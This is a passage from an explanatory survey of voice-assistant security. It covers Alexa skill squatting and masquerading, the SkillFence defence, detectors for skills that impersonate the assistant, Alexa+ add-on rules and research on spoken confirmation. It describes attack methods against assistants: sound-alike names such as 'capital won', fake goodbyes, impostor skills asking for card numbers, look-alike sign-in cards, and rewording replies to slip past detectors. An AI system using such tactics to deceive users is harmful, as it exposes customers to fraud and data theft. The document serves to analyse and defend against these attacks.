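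Catching every confusable pair would mean rejecting far more names. *SkillFence* measures the distance between names on a different scale, adjusted for their length. In its trials, Alexa never opened the wrong skill when two names were more than 400 apart. But about 5% of all pairs among the 51,964 skills in the study were closer than that, so the average skill had roughly 2,600 others that close. A store that refused every name within 400 of an existing one would accept hardly any new names.

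A strict rule also favours whoever registers first. On Google's store, which refused near matches, outside developers took names that overlapped with those of Lyft and Papa John's, and the companies could then not register them. *SkillFence* warns that someone could register a skill for Fitbit and demand a large sum for the name. A store can settle such disputes by asking for proof of a trademark, but this doesn't help with ordinary words that nobody owns, like "sleep sounds".

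### What Amazon's naming rules cover

Zhang and colleagues reported their attacks to Amazon and Google in February 2018. Both companies acknowledged that the problems were new and serious, and met the team several times before May. By then, according to the team, Amazon still could not stop squatting. Its only protection against masquerading was to detect empty recordings, which a skill can use to stay open after a false goodbye.

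Amazon's current rules for skill names address part of the problem. Besides requiring names to be phonetically distinct, Amazon bars certain words outright. Here is how its English-language rules apply to names like those in the attacks:

| Name | Relevant rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds app | No "app" or "skill" | Barred |
| sleep sounds for me | No connecting words such as "for" | Barred |
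| capital won | Must be phonetically distinct and not infringe a brand | Barred, if a reviewer notices |
| sleep sounds please | None, since "please" is not a listed word | Allowed |
| me a dog fact | No launch words such as "tell", but the name leaves "tell" out | Allowed |
| sleep sounds, when another skill has the name | None on uniqueness, though Amazon may reject generic names | Usually allowed |

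The rule on how names sound works only if reviewers apply it, and Amazon's reviewers approved "phit bit". In 2022, *SkillFence* reported that Amazon's guidelines prohibited duplicate names but that Amazon did not enforce the ban. The current English list of rules does not include that ban.

Brands have more protection. Amazon's *Design the Invocation Name for Your Skill* allows "roomba" only if the developer can document owning the brand, and Amazon's *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills* bars skills that falsely claim to be a company's official skill. A squatter could get around the second rule by never mentioning the company and letting the user assume the connection.

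Amazon leaves some of the checking for confusing names to developers. Its *Steps to Avoid Overlaps When Choosing an Invocation Name* (2021) tells developers whose invocation names clash with Alexa's own commands to add a word and to test whether Alexa opens the right skill. This test covers only the skills in the store that day. If a skill with a similar-sounding name appears later, the first developer cannot change their skill's invocation name, because Amazon does not allow this after publication.

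### Reviewing how a skill behaves

Amazon's reviewers also try out each skill to check that its main functions work and match its description in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's *Functional Testing for a Custom Skill*. An impostor can easily pass this test. For example, a skill named "sleep sounds please" can pass by playing sleep sounds as described.

Stricter testing would not fully solve the problem either. Reviewers see only the replies the developer's server sends, and *SkillFence* points out that not even Amazon can read the code. The developer can also change the code after approval, as happened with the joke skill that later asked "Are you home alone?"

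A store can keep testing skills after publication. Zhang and colleagues suggested a chatbot that would open skills and talk to them automatically, and other researchers have since built such programs. Vumetric's *Amazon Dismisses Claims Alexa 'Skills' Can Bypass Security Vetting Process* (2021) reports that an Amazon spokesperson told the news site Threatpost in February 2021 that the company continually monitors live skills for malicious behaviour. Monitoring should catch a skill that misbehaves with everyone, but a tester would need many conversations to catch one whose server asks for a card number only one time in a hundred.

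Facts about the developer are harder to change than a skill's replies. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* says the address of a skill's login page must reflect the brand, skill or developer name, and a developer using an outside login service must own the domain of that page. A strict ownership check would have stopped "phit bit", which listed Fitbit's own login address. *SkillFence* says that approving the skill broke several of Amazon's existing security policies, so the weakness was in enforcement. A squatter can also avoid the login page rules by having the skill ask its questions aloud.

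### Allowing only the skills a person is likely to want

*SkillFence* is a browser extension that uses the websites and phone apps a person has used to decide which Alexa skills may open. It relies on the idea that people who want a company's skill have usually used its website or app already. For example, someone who says "open Fitbit" has probably visited fitbit.com.

Every five minutes the extension reads the user's browsing history and list of Android apps. It counts a website only if the user has visited it in several sessions and opened at least three pages each time, so one misleading link is not enough to get a site counted.

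The extension then has to match the website to the right skill. It looks for a link from the company's website to the skill's page in Amazon's store, such as the one on Capital One's website. An impostor can't add that link without breaking into the site. The extension can't rely on the skill's own store listing, because an impostor can copy the real company's web addresses into its listing.

Finally, the extension enables the matching skill and disables every skill whose name is within 400 of it. This works because Alexa favours enabled skills. The team tested it on eight groups of skills with identical names, using synthetic and recorded human speech. With every skill in its default state, the wrong skill opened in 7 of 16 trials. With one skill enabled and the others disabled, the wrong skill never opened in 56 trials, although no skill opened in 12 of them.

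To see how the extension would work for real customers, the team recruited 116 people who owned an Alexa device and an Android phone. It collected data on their apps, their relevant browsing history and the skills they said they used. It then set up a test account for each person, ran the extension's matching on their data and compared the result with the skills they had reported. The test covered only skills that link to an outside account, which are the most attractive targets.

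The paper's summary says that the extension secured 90.83% of the skills a person will need. This is 100% minus the false rejection rate, the 9.17% of needed skills that the extension disabled because they sounded like another skill the person appeared to use. But "secured" is too strong, because the 90.83% includes any needed skills that the extension neither enabled nor disabled, which are as exposed as before.

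The extension failed to disable 19.83% of possible squatters (its false acceptance rate) because it had not recognised that the person used the target skill. The team counted a skill as a possible squatter if the person did not use it and its name was within 400 of one they did use. None of these skills were known attackers.

The team also played requests for the skills that people used, before and after running the extension:

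| Across all 116 users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right skill opened | 194 | 251 |
| Wrong skill opened | 23 | 6 |

Of the 57 extra successes, about 40 came from requests that had previously opened nothing. For the average user, the wrong skill opened in 6.2% of trials before the extension and 1.8% after. The 6.2% is a more realistic estimate of everyday confusion than the 28% the same team found when it tested names chosen for their similarity, though it covers only skills that link to an account.

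These results assume more cooperation from companies than the team found. Only 474 of the 3,659 skills that link to accounts, or 13%, had a link from the company's website that the team could find. Of the 162 skills that participants used, 72 were missing from the extension's table, and the team checked and added them by hand. One developer, OurGroceries, added a link when the team asked. Amazon could get the rest to add one by requiring it before a skill is published.

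The extension compares the browsing history with its table inside the browser and sends none of the history to its makers. When it enables a skill, however, Amazon can infer that the person has visited that company's website, even if they never use the skill. *SkillFence* treats this as a small leak compared with what voice assistants already collect. It would matter more for a clinic's skill than for a pizza shop's. The person also has to trust the extension with their history and with control over their Alexa skills.

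Setting up the extension takes about an hour, because Amazon lets customers enable or disable only one skill at a time. Each change takes around three seconds, so an hour is enough for about 1,200 skills. The team did not study whether people would accept the wait, or finding a skill they wanted disabled. The extension does nothing for people who use a service only by voice, since they leave no history for it to read.

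### Detecting a skill that pretends to be the assistant

A skill that someone opened on purpose can still imitate Alexa or pretend to switch to another skill. Amazon's skill policy prohibits portraying Alexa in a way that could cause confusion with an official Amazon experience. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that Amazon or Google could run on their own servers to enforce a rule like this during a conversation.

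The response checker compares each reply from a skill with a list of phrases that only the assistant should use. Attackers can reword these phrases, so the checker compares meanings as well as exact words. It uses a neural network to convert each sentence into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how similar the reply's numbers are to each phrase's, from 0 to 1. If a reply scores above 0.8 against any phrase and the user then says something that sounds like a command to the assistant, the system warns the user.

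The team chose 0.8 because genuine replies from skills scored at most 0.79, while computer-generated rewordings of the assistant's phrases scored at least 0.83. That gap is narrow, and the genuine replies came only from the team's own sleep-sound skills and 20 popular ones. An attacker would also look for wording that scores low. A bedtime skill that says "sweet dreams" might convince a user that it had closed without resembling any phrase on the list.

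The other detector, the user intention classifier, looks for requests meant for the assistant that went to the running skill instead. These can be hard to identify because the same words can fit either. Someone using a sleep-sound skill who says "play thunderstorm sounds" may want a sound from that skill or a different skill named "Thunderstorm Sounds". The classifier considers how closely the request resembles known system commands, whether it contains another skill's name, and how well it fits the running skill's last reply and store description.

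To train and test the classifier, two experts labelled 550 conversations. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so even people find some of these requests ambiguous. Few of the requests were attempts to switch, so the team replaced some of the others with commands for opening skills until it had 1,100 examples of each kind. On this balanced set, 96.48% of the classifier's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 95.16% of the real attempts (its recall).

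Precision depends on how common the attempts are. If *p* is the share of requests that are attempts to switch, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of ordinary requests that set off a false alarm, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In the balanced set *p* is 0.5, so a precision of 96.48% implies that *f* is about 3.5%. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are attempts to switch, close to the rate of explicit attempts to open another skill in the sleep-sound trial. The classifier would catch about 48 of them and raise about 345 false alarms among the other 9,950 requests, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

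The classifier had a much lower false-alarm rate on the real requests from the trial than in the balanced test. It flagged 341 of 9,582 requests, and the team confirmed that 326 were attempts to switch, a precision of 95.6%. These included requests for the weather or the news and attempts to open another skill. If the classifier caught 95% of such requests, they made up about 3.6% of the total, and the false-alarm rate was 0.16%. The rate from the balanced test would have produced about 320 false alarms instead of 15.

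| Share of requests that are attempts to switch | Precision if 3.5% of ordinary requests cause false alarms | Precision if 0.16% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 3.6% | 51% | 95.6% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that people say similar things to a sleep-sound skill every night, so ordinary requests are easy to recognise. Some of the training examples also came from conversations with the same skills. A quiz or chat skill, where users can say almost anything, would be a harder test. Recall on the real requests is unknown because nobody labelled all 9,582 of them.

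A correct alarm means only that the user seems to have misunderstood who was listening, and the skill may not be malicious. A reminder of which skill is running would help whether or not that skill is honest. In the team's tests, the two detectors caught all 25 simulated attacks, 15 with requests to switch and 10 with false goodbyes. But the team wrote those attacks itself, and it expects attackers to find ways around the detectors once they know how the detectors work.

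### New rules for Alexa+

The biggest change since 2022 is in how Amazon connects outside services to Alexa+. Amazon calls these services add-ons, and its July 2026 developer pages set stricter rules for them than for skills.

An add-on's name in the store is now also its invocation name, according to Amazon's *Design Guide*. Under Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, developers must submit documents proving their right to use a brand, and their name must match the one on the documents. A financial add-on also needs authorisation from a verified representative of the bank. Amazon says it will reject near-duplicates of existing items, but does not say whether it compares names by sound.

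Each add-on must show a one-time permission prompt explaining what data it will receive before the customer first uses it. This restores part of the step that Amazon removed for skills in 2017. Add-ons may not collect private personal information by voice, which in principle prohibits a squatter's simplest method, asking the customer for it.

Alexa+ also gives developers less control over the conversation. Customers normally open an add-on by name, and if several could handle a request, Alexa asks which one they want, according to Amazon's *Design Guide*. Add-ons that meet Amazon's quality standard can open without being named. Alexa decides what to say aloud, which should make it harder for an add-on to fake a goodbye, although Alexa still relies on the data the add-on returns.

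Asking the customer to choose helps only if the options sound different. On a speaker without a screen, a customer can't tell "Capital One" from "Capital Won". *SkillFence* objected in 2022 that a customer choosing between two skills has no secure way to tell which is genuine.

Amazon's *MCP requirements for Alexa+* says that Alexa+ updates its information about an add-on's tools only when the developer deploys a new version, so a developer cannot quietly rewrite a tool's description to attract more requests. But Alexa+ sends each call to the developer's server, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle*, and the server can return different answers after approval. The server can also ask for more information during a request. Alexa+ tries to supply it from the context before asking the customer, so a dishonest add-on might obtain details that the customer never meant to give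 it.

Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* says Amazon will suppress live add-ons that fall below its standards. The criteria, which the page describes as preliminary, mostly concern whether an add-on completes its tasks and displays properly. No published study appears to have tested these rules by submitting a deceptive add-on, as researchers did with skills.

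## Asking the user to confirm

An assistant can also check a request with the user, usually through a read-back, in which it repeats what it understood and waits for a correction. A read-back helps only if the user notices the mistake and objects, and the assistant understands the objection.

### Collecting one missing detail

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested voice agents on a very simple job that calls for a read-back. The agent phones a customer whose record lacks a detail, asks for it and submits the answer once. The 200 tasks cover ten kinds of detail, including people's names, dates, email addresses and medicines. Half of the values of each kind are hard, such as rare names. A task succeeds only if the submitted value is exactly right.

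A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer, and it was unusually helpful. It spelled accurately when the agent asked, confirmed correct read-backs and corrected wrong ones. Each task ran three times, once in ordinary sound, once in heavy noise, and once with interruptions and restarts. An agent that did the same job in text got all 200 tasks right.

Ray and Barres tested four configurations of three companies' voice models. In one set of calls, the agent decided when to check a value. In the other, its instructions required spelling or reading back the value, correcting any errors and getting confirmation before submitting it.

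| | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2, very high reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks right in all three sound conditions** | | | | |
| Agent decides when to check | 15% | 20% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Instructions prescribe the checks | 45.5% | 38.5% | 37% | 54% |
| **When the agent decides** | | | | |
| First value it recorded was wrong | not given | 69% | 65% | 42% |
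| Wrong values that it checked | not given | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| Correct values that it checked | not given | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| Checked errors that ended up correct | not given | 27% | 37% | 24% |

The prescribed checks raised success by 14 to 31 points and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. That is a large gain from changing the instructions, but even Grok still failed almost half the tasks in at least one sound condition.

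The main difficulty was correcting errors, not asking about them. Grok checked nearly everything, yet only 24% of the errors it checked ended up correct. The customer was ready to supply the right value, but the agents often kept their mistake or made up a replacement. Across 347 wrong first values, the share that ended up correct was 10% with no repair step, 26% after a read-back alone, 24% after spelling alone and 35% after both. The agents chose which values to check, and may have checked the harder ones more, so these figures don't measure exactly what each check adds.

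Accuracy varied widely with the kind of detail. When agents decided for themselves, they got 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers right in all three conditions, but only 3% of invented names and 2% of medicines. Many companies and skills have invented names.

Errors also add up when a call collects several details. In calls that collected three, each detail was right 75% of the time, but all three were right in only 53% of calls. Checking each value as it came in and letting the agent try again if it was wrong raised success on calls with several details from 64% to 82%. A real company can do this only for details it can look up, such as a booking reference.

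Ray works for Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and Barres works for Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies. Both companies supported the work, and Sierra has an interest in showing that a voice model needs a good procedure around it. The code is public, so others can check the results.

### What listeners miss

The simulated customer received the agent's words as text, so, unlike a person, it could not mishear a read-back. In *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, Hong and Findlater (2018) found that people who listened to a recogniser's output missed more than half of its errors. Pauses between words helped, but replaying the output did not.

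Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 people record short sentences and listen to Google's transcripts of them. The participants knew that they were looking for mistakes, and 94% said that mistakes were easy to spot at normal speed, but they located only 49% of the mistakes. They found 62% of the missing words and 49% of the wrong ones, but only 2% of the words that the recogniser had added. Users might do somewhat better with a yes-or-no question, which is easier than locating an error, but someone cooking dinner is also listening less carefully than a paid participant.

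Slowing the playback only when the recogniser was unsure of its result worked better than slowing all of it. Participants judged 85% of sentences correctly, compared with 76% when all the playback was slowed, and spent only a third of a second longer per sentence than at normal speed. The improvement from 80% at normal speed could be chance. This method also can't help when the recogniser is confident but wrong.

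Some systems save time by confirming what they heard as part of the next question. A caller to a Dutch train timetable service asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller had to answer the question and reject part of it at the same time. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) reports that users of a Swedish system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city left 82% of such errors uncorrected. Skantze thinks the system's intonation was partly responsible, because users often did not realise it was checking anything.

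A direct question ("So you want to travel to Winsum?") is clearer, but people don't always answer it with a yes or a no. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) studied 120 calls to two Dutch timetable systems. When a direct question contained an error, only 56.6% of callers used "no" or a similar word. Others might just give the right station, so a system that listens only for "no" will miss some objections. The analysis excluded callers who had accepted a wrong result, so it can't show how many did.

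### The Portland message

An assistant can also hear a confirmation that nobody gave. In May 2018 a woman near Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle, who had received a recording of the couple discussing hardwood floors at home. The employee thought someone had hacked the couple's device, according to AP's *Amazon* (2018).

*Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018) gives Amazon's explanation. An Echo woke to a word that sounded like "Alexa" and mistook the conversation that followed for a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched part of the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then said the name, asked if it was right, and mistook another part of the conversation for "right".

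Amazon called this an unlikely string of events, and four mistakes in a row would be very unlikely if they were independent. These were not, because once Alexa had taken the couple's conversation for speech addressed to it, every answer it heard came from that conversation. Alexa asked the kind of direct question that designers recommend, but the couple evidently did not know they were answering it. Only Amazon has given an account of what happened inside the device.

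Newer assistants face a related problem when several people are talking. *Still Between Us?* (2026) tests them on conversations in which a second person questions or contradicts a request. In one, a user orders a pepperoni pizza and someone else says they should get a potato pizza from another restaurant. An assistant that has just asked "Is that right?" may mistake a bystander's reply for the user's.

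### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes some of the user's time, so an assistant should ask only if it expects to save more than that. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant has misunderstood, *L* the loss if it acts on the mistake, *r* the share of mistakes that the user catches when asked, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting at once loses *pL* on average. Asking first costs *c* and still lets through the mistakes that the user misses, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper if

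$$p \times r \times L > c$$

Here are some invented examples, with *c* at 5 cents, or about ten seconds of someone's time at $18 an hour:

| Request | *p* | *r* | *L* | *p* × *r* × *L* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 10% | 60% | $0.05 | $0.003 | No |
| Order batteries, with free returns | 5% | 60% | $3 | $0.09 | Yes, just |
| Book a non-refundable flight | 3% | 60% | $300 | $5.40 | Yes |

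The assistant is most likely to be wrong about the song, but that is the one request it shouldn't check.

Designers and test makers already follow something like this rule. The software company Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* recommends a direct question when the recogniser is unsure, when the action cannot be undone, or before a payment. In *EVA-Bench*, agents should clear up any doubt before changing a record, but needn't do so before a simple lookup. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking. One example of a harmful mistake is sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

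In Wang and colleagues' test, errors in numbers and negations broke far more tool calls than errors in function words did, which suggests that a short read-back should include the amount and the date.

Skantze worked out a fuller version in 2007, comparing the system's options by how many syllables they would add to the conversation, because the total number of syllables was the best predictor of how satisfied users were. A misheard destination added 261.6 syllables on average. If a user asks for an ATM, then by Skantze's figures the system should accept what it heard when the chance of error is below about 3.5%, and ask "An ATM?" when it is between 3.5% and about 53%. Above that, it should discard its guess and ask the user to repeat the request. When a user mentioned seeing a two-storey building, asking for confirmation was never worthwhile, because that detail ruled out few locations.

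Skantze's calculation assumes that nobody ever confirms a wrong guess (*r* = 1). The listening tests and the Portland case show that *r* is lower.

A mistake also does less harm if the user can easily correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that simulates the likely answers to a question and asks only if it estimates that the result will be better than acting at once, even allowing for the burden of asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit. These tests used text. A voice assistant that lets customers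 cancel an order within an hour could skip some questions for the same reason, provided that they find out what it ordered.

Asking the user to confirm does not help after the assistant has acted. Under the scoring that Ivry and colleagues propose, an agent fails the task if it sends a package to the wrong address, even if it then reaches its goal by canceling the order and placing the right one.

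### Users who stop listening

The rule treats each question separately, but someone who hears the same question all day may start saying "yes" without listening. If an assistant checks every request and is wrong once in a hundred, the user has to say "yes" 99 times for each "no". Suppose this habit lowers *r* from 60% to 10%. Asking about the flight would then save 90 cents on average instead of $5.40, and the user would miss nine in ten mistakes. Needless questions about songs can therefore make the user less likely to catch a mistake about the flight.

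Nobody appears to have measured how quickly this happens with voice assistants. The nearest evidence concerns the effort of answering. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as text-based customer-service agents with simulated customers. It rated each question's burden on the user by how much effort it took to read and whether it was worth asking. A pointless question might ask a customer to confirm their only order. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the total burden by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned without a limit. When an agent also checked each question against what the user had already said, the burden fell by another 13%.

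The score seems to reflect how much effort a conversation takes. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched the score 75% of the time. But the study did not follow anyone over weeks, and the limit did not apply to confirmations that a company's policy required. It therefore supports cutting pointless questions, but provides little evidence about how many payment confirmations a person can hear before they stop paying attention.

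### When the impostor's name sounds right

The rule also works only if the user can hear the difference between what they asked for and what the assistant understood. A skill squatter can choose a name that the user can't tell apart by ear from the one they asked for.

| The user wants | The assistant reads back | What could alert the user |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One | "capital won" | Nothing, because the names sound the same |
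| Sleep Sounds | "sleep sounds please" | One polite extra word |
| Coal | "call" | One vowel |
| Florida Snake Quiz | "Florida state quiz" | One different word |
| True Bank, but says "Truth Bank" | "Truth Bank" | Nothing, because it repeats what the user said |

Suppose 2% of requests for a bank reach an impostor, and each of these mistakes costs the customer $2,000. If customers caught 60% of the mistakes, asking them to confirm would save $24 a request on average. If the impostor were called "capital won", they would catch almost none, so *r* and the saving would both be near zero. A designer who had measured *r* on ordinary mistakes would still expect to save $24 a request and might consider the problem solved.

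Added words may be nearly as hard to catch, since Nowrin and Vertanen's listeners located only 2% of them. But their recogniser added the words by accident, and they don't report how many there were, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often users would notice an added "please".

Spelling the name aloud would distinguish "won" from "one", but it takes several seconds, and people would have to listen to the letters. It would not distinguish two skills with identical names. Ray and Barres' results can't show how well spelling aloud works here, because the customer in their tests received the agent's words as text and would see a wrong spelling at once.

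The assistant itself also has to ask the user to confirm before it opens a skill. Once an impostor's skill is open, it can ask the user to confirm anything, in Alexa's voice.

### Checks that do not depend on the name's sound

To help users catch a sound-alike, the assistant has to tell them something that an impostor can't imitate. One option is the developer's name. "Capital Won, by an independent developer" would sound wrong to many customers, and the tests of spoken cues that followed Major and colleagues' survey suggest that such labels help. They would help less with people who, like many in that survey, don't know that outside developers make skills. The store must also verify the name, because a developer can claim anything in a description, and some of the models that Anbiaee and colleagues tested were more likely to choose a tool that claimed official approval.

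A screen shows the spelling, but an attacker may control part of what appears on it. In an example from Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019), a user who has not signed in asks the American Express skill for a bank transfer, and Alexa prompts them to sign in on their phone. The team found that if a skill named "Am X" existed, Alexa chose it over "Amex" every time, and they made a sign-in card that looked almost the same as the real one. They did not test this on customers, so it is unknown how many would have noticed. A screen is more useful if the assistant itself displays the verified company name where a skill can't change it.

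Linking an account offers better protection because the customer has to enable the right skill first, which kept the wrong one from opening in the *SkillFence* trials. A bank that already knows the customer can also mention something an impostor would not know, such as the amount of the last payment. The customer is most vulnerable at the first sign-in, which the "Am X" card imitates.

A purchase code checks the speaker but doesn't verify the seller. Amazon's optional spoken code should stop a television presenter from ordering dollhouses in viewers' homes, and a similar code for messages would probably have prevented the Portland recording from going out, since a private conversation is unlikely to contain the right digits. But a customer who reaches "Capital Won" instead of Capital One knows the code and will say it, and anyone in the room can hear it. If the impostor asks for the code,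 it can steal that too. Nobody appears to have tested purchase codes against squatters. A stronger version would send the code to the customer's phone with the payee's verified name and the amount, so the customer can check both before approving the payment.
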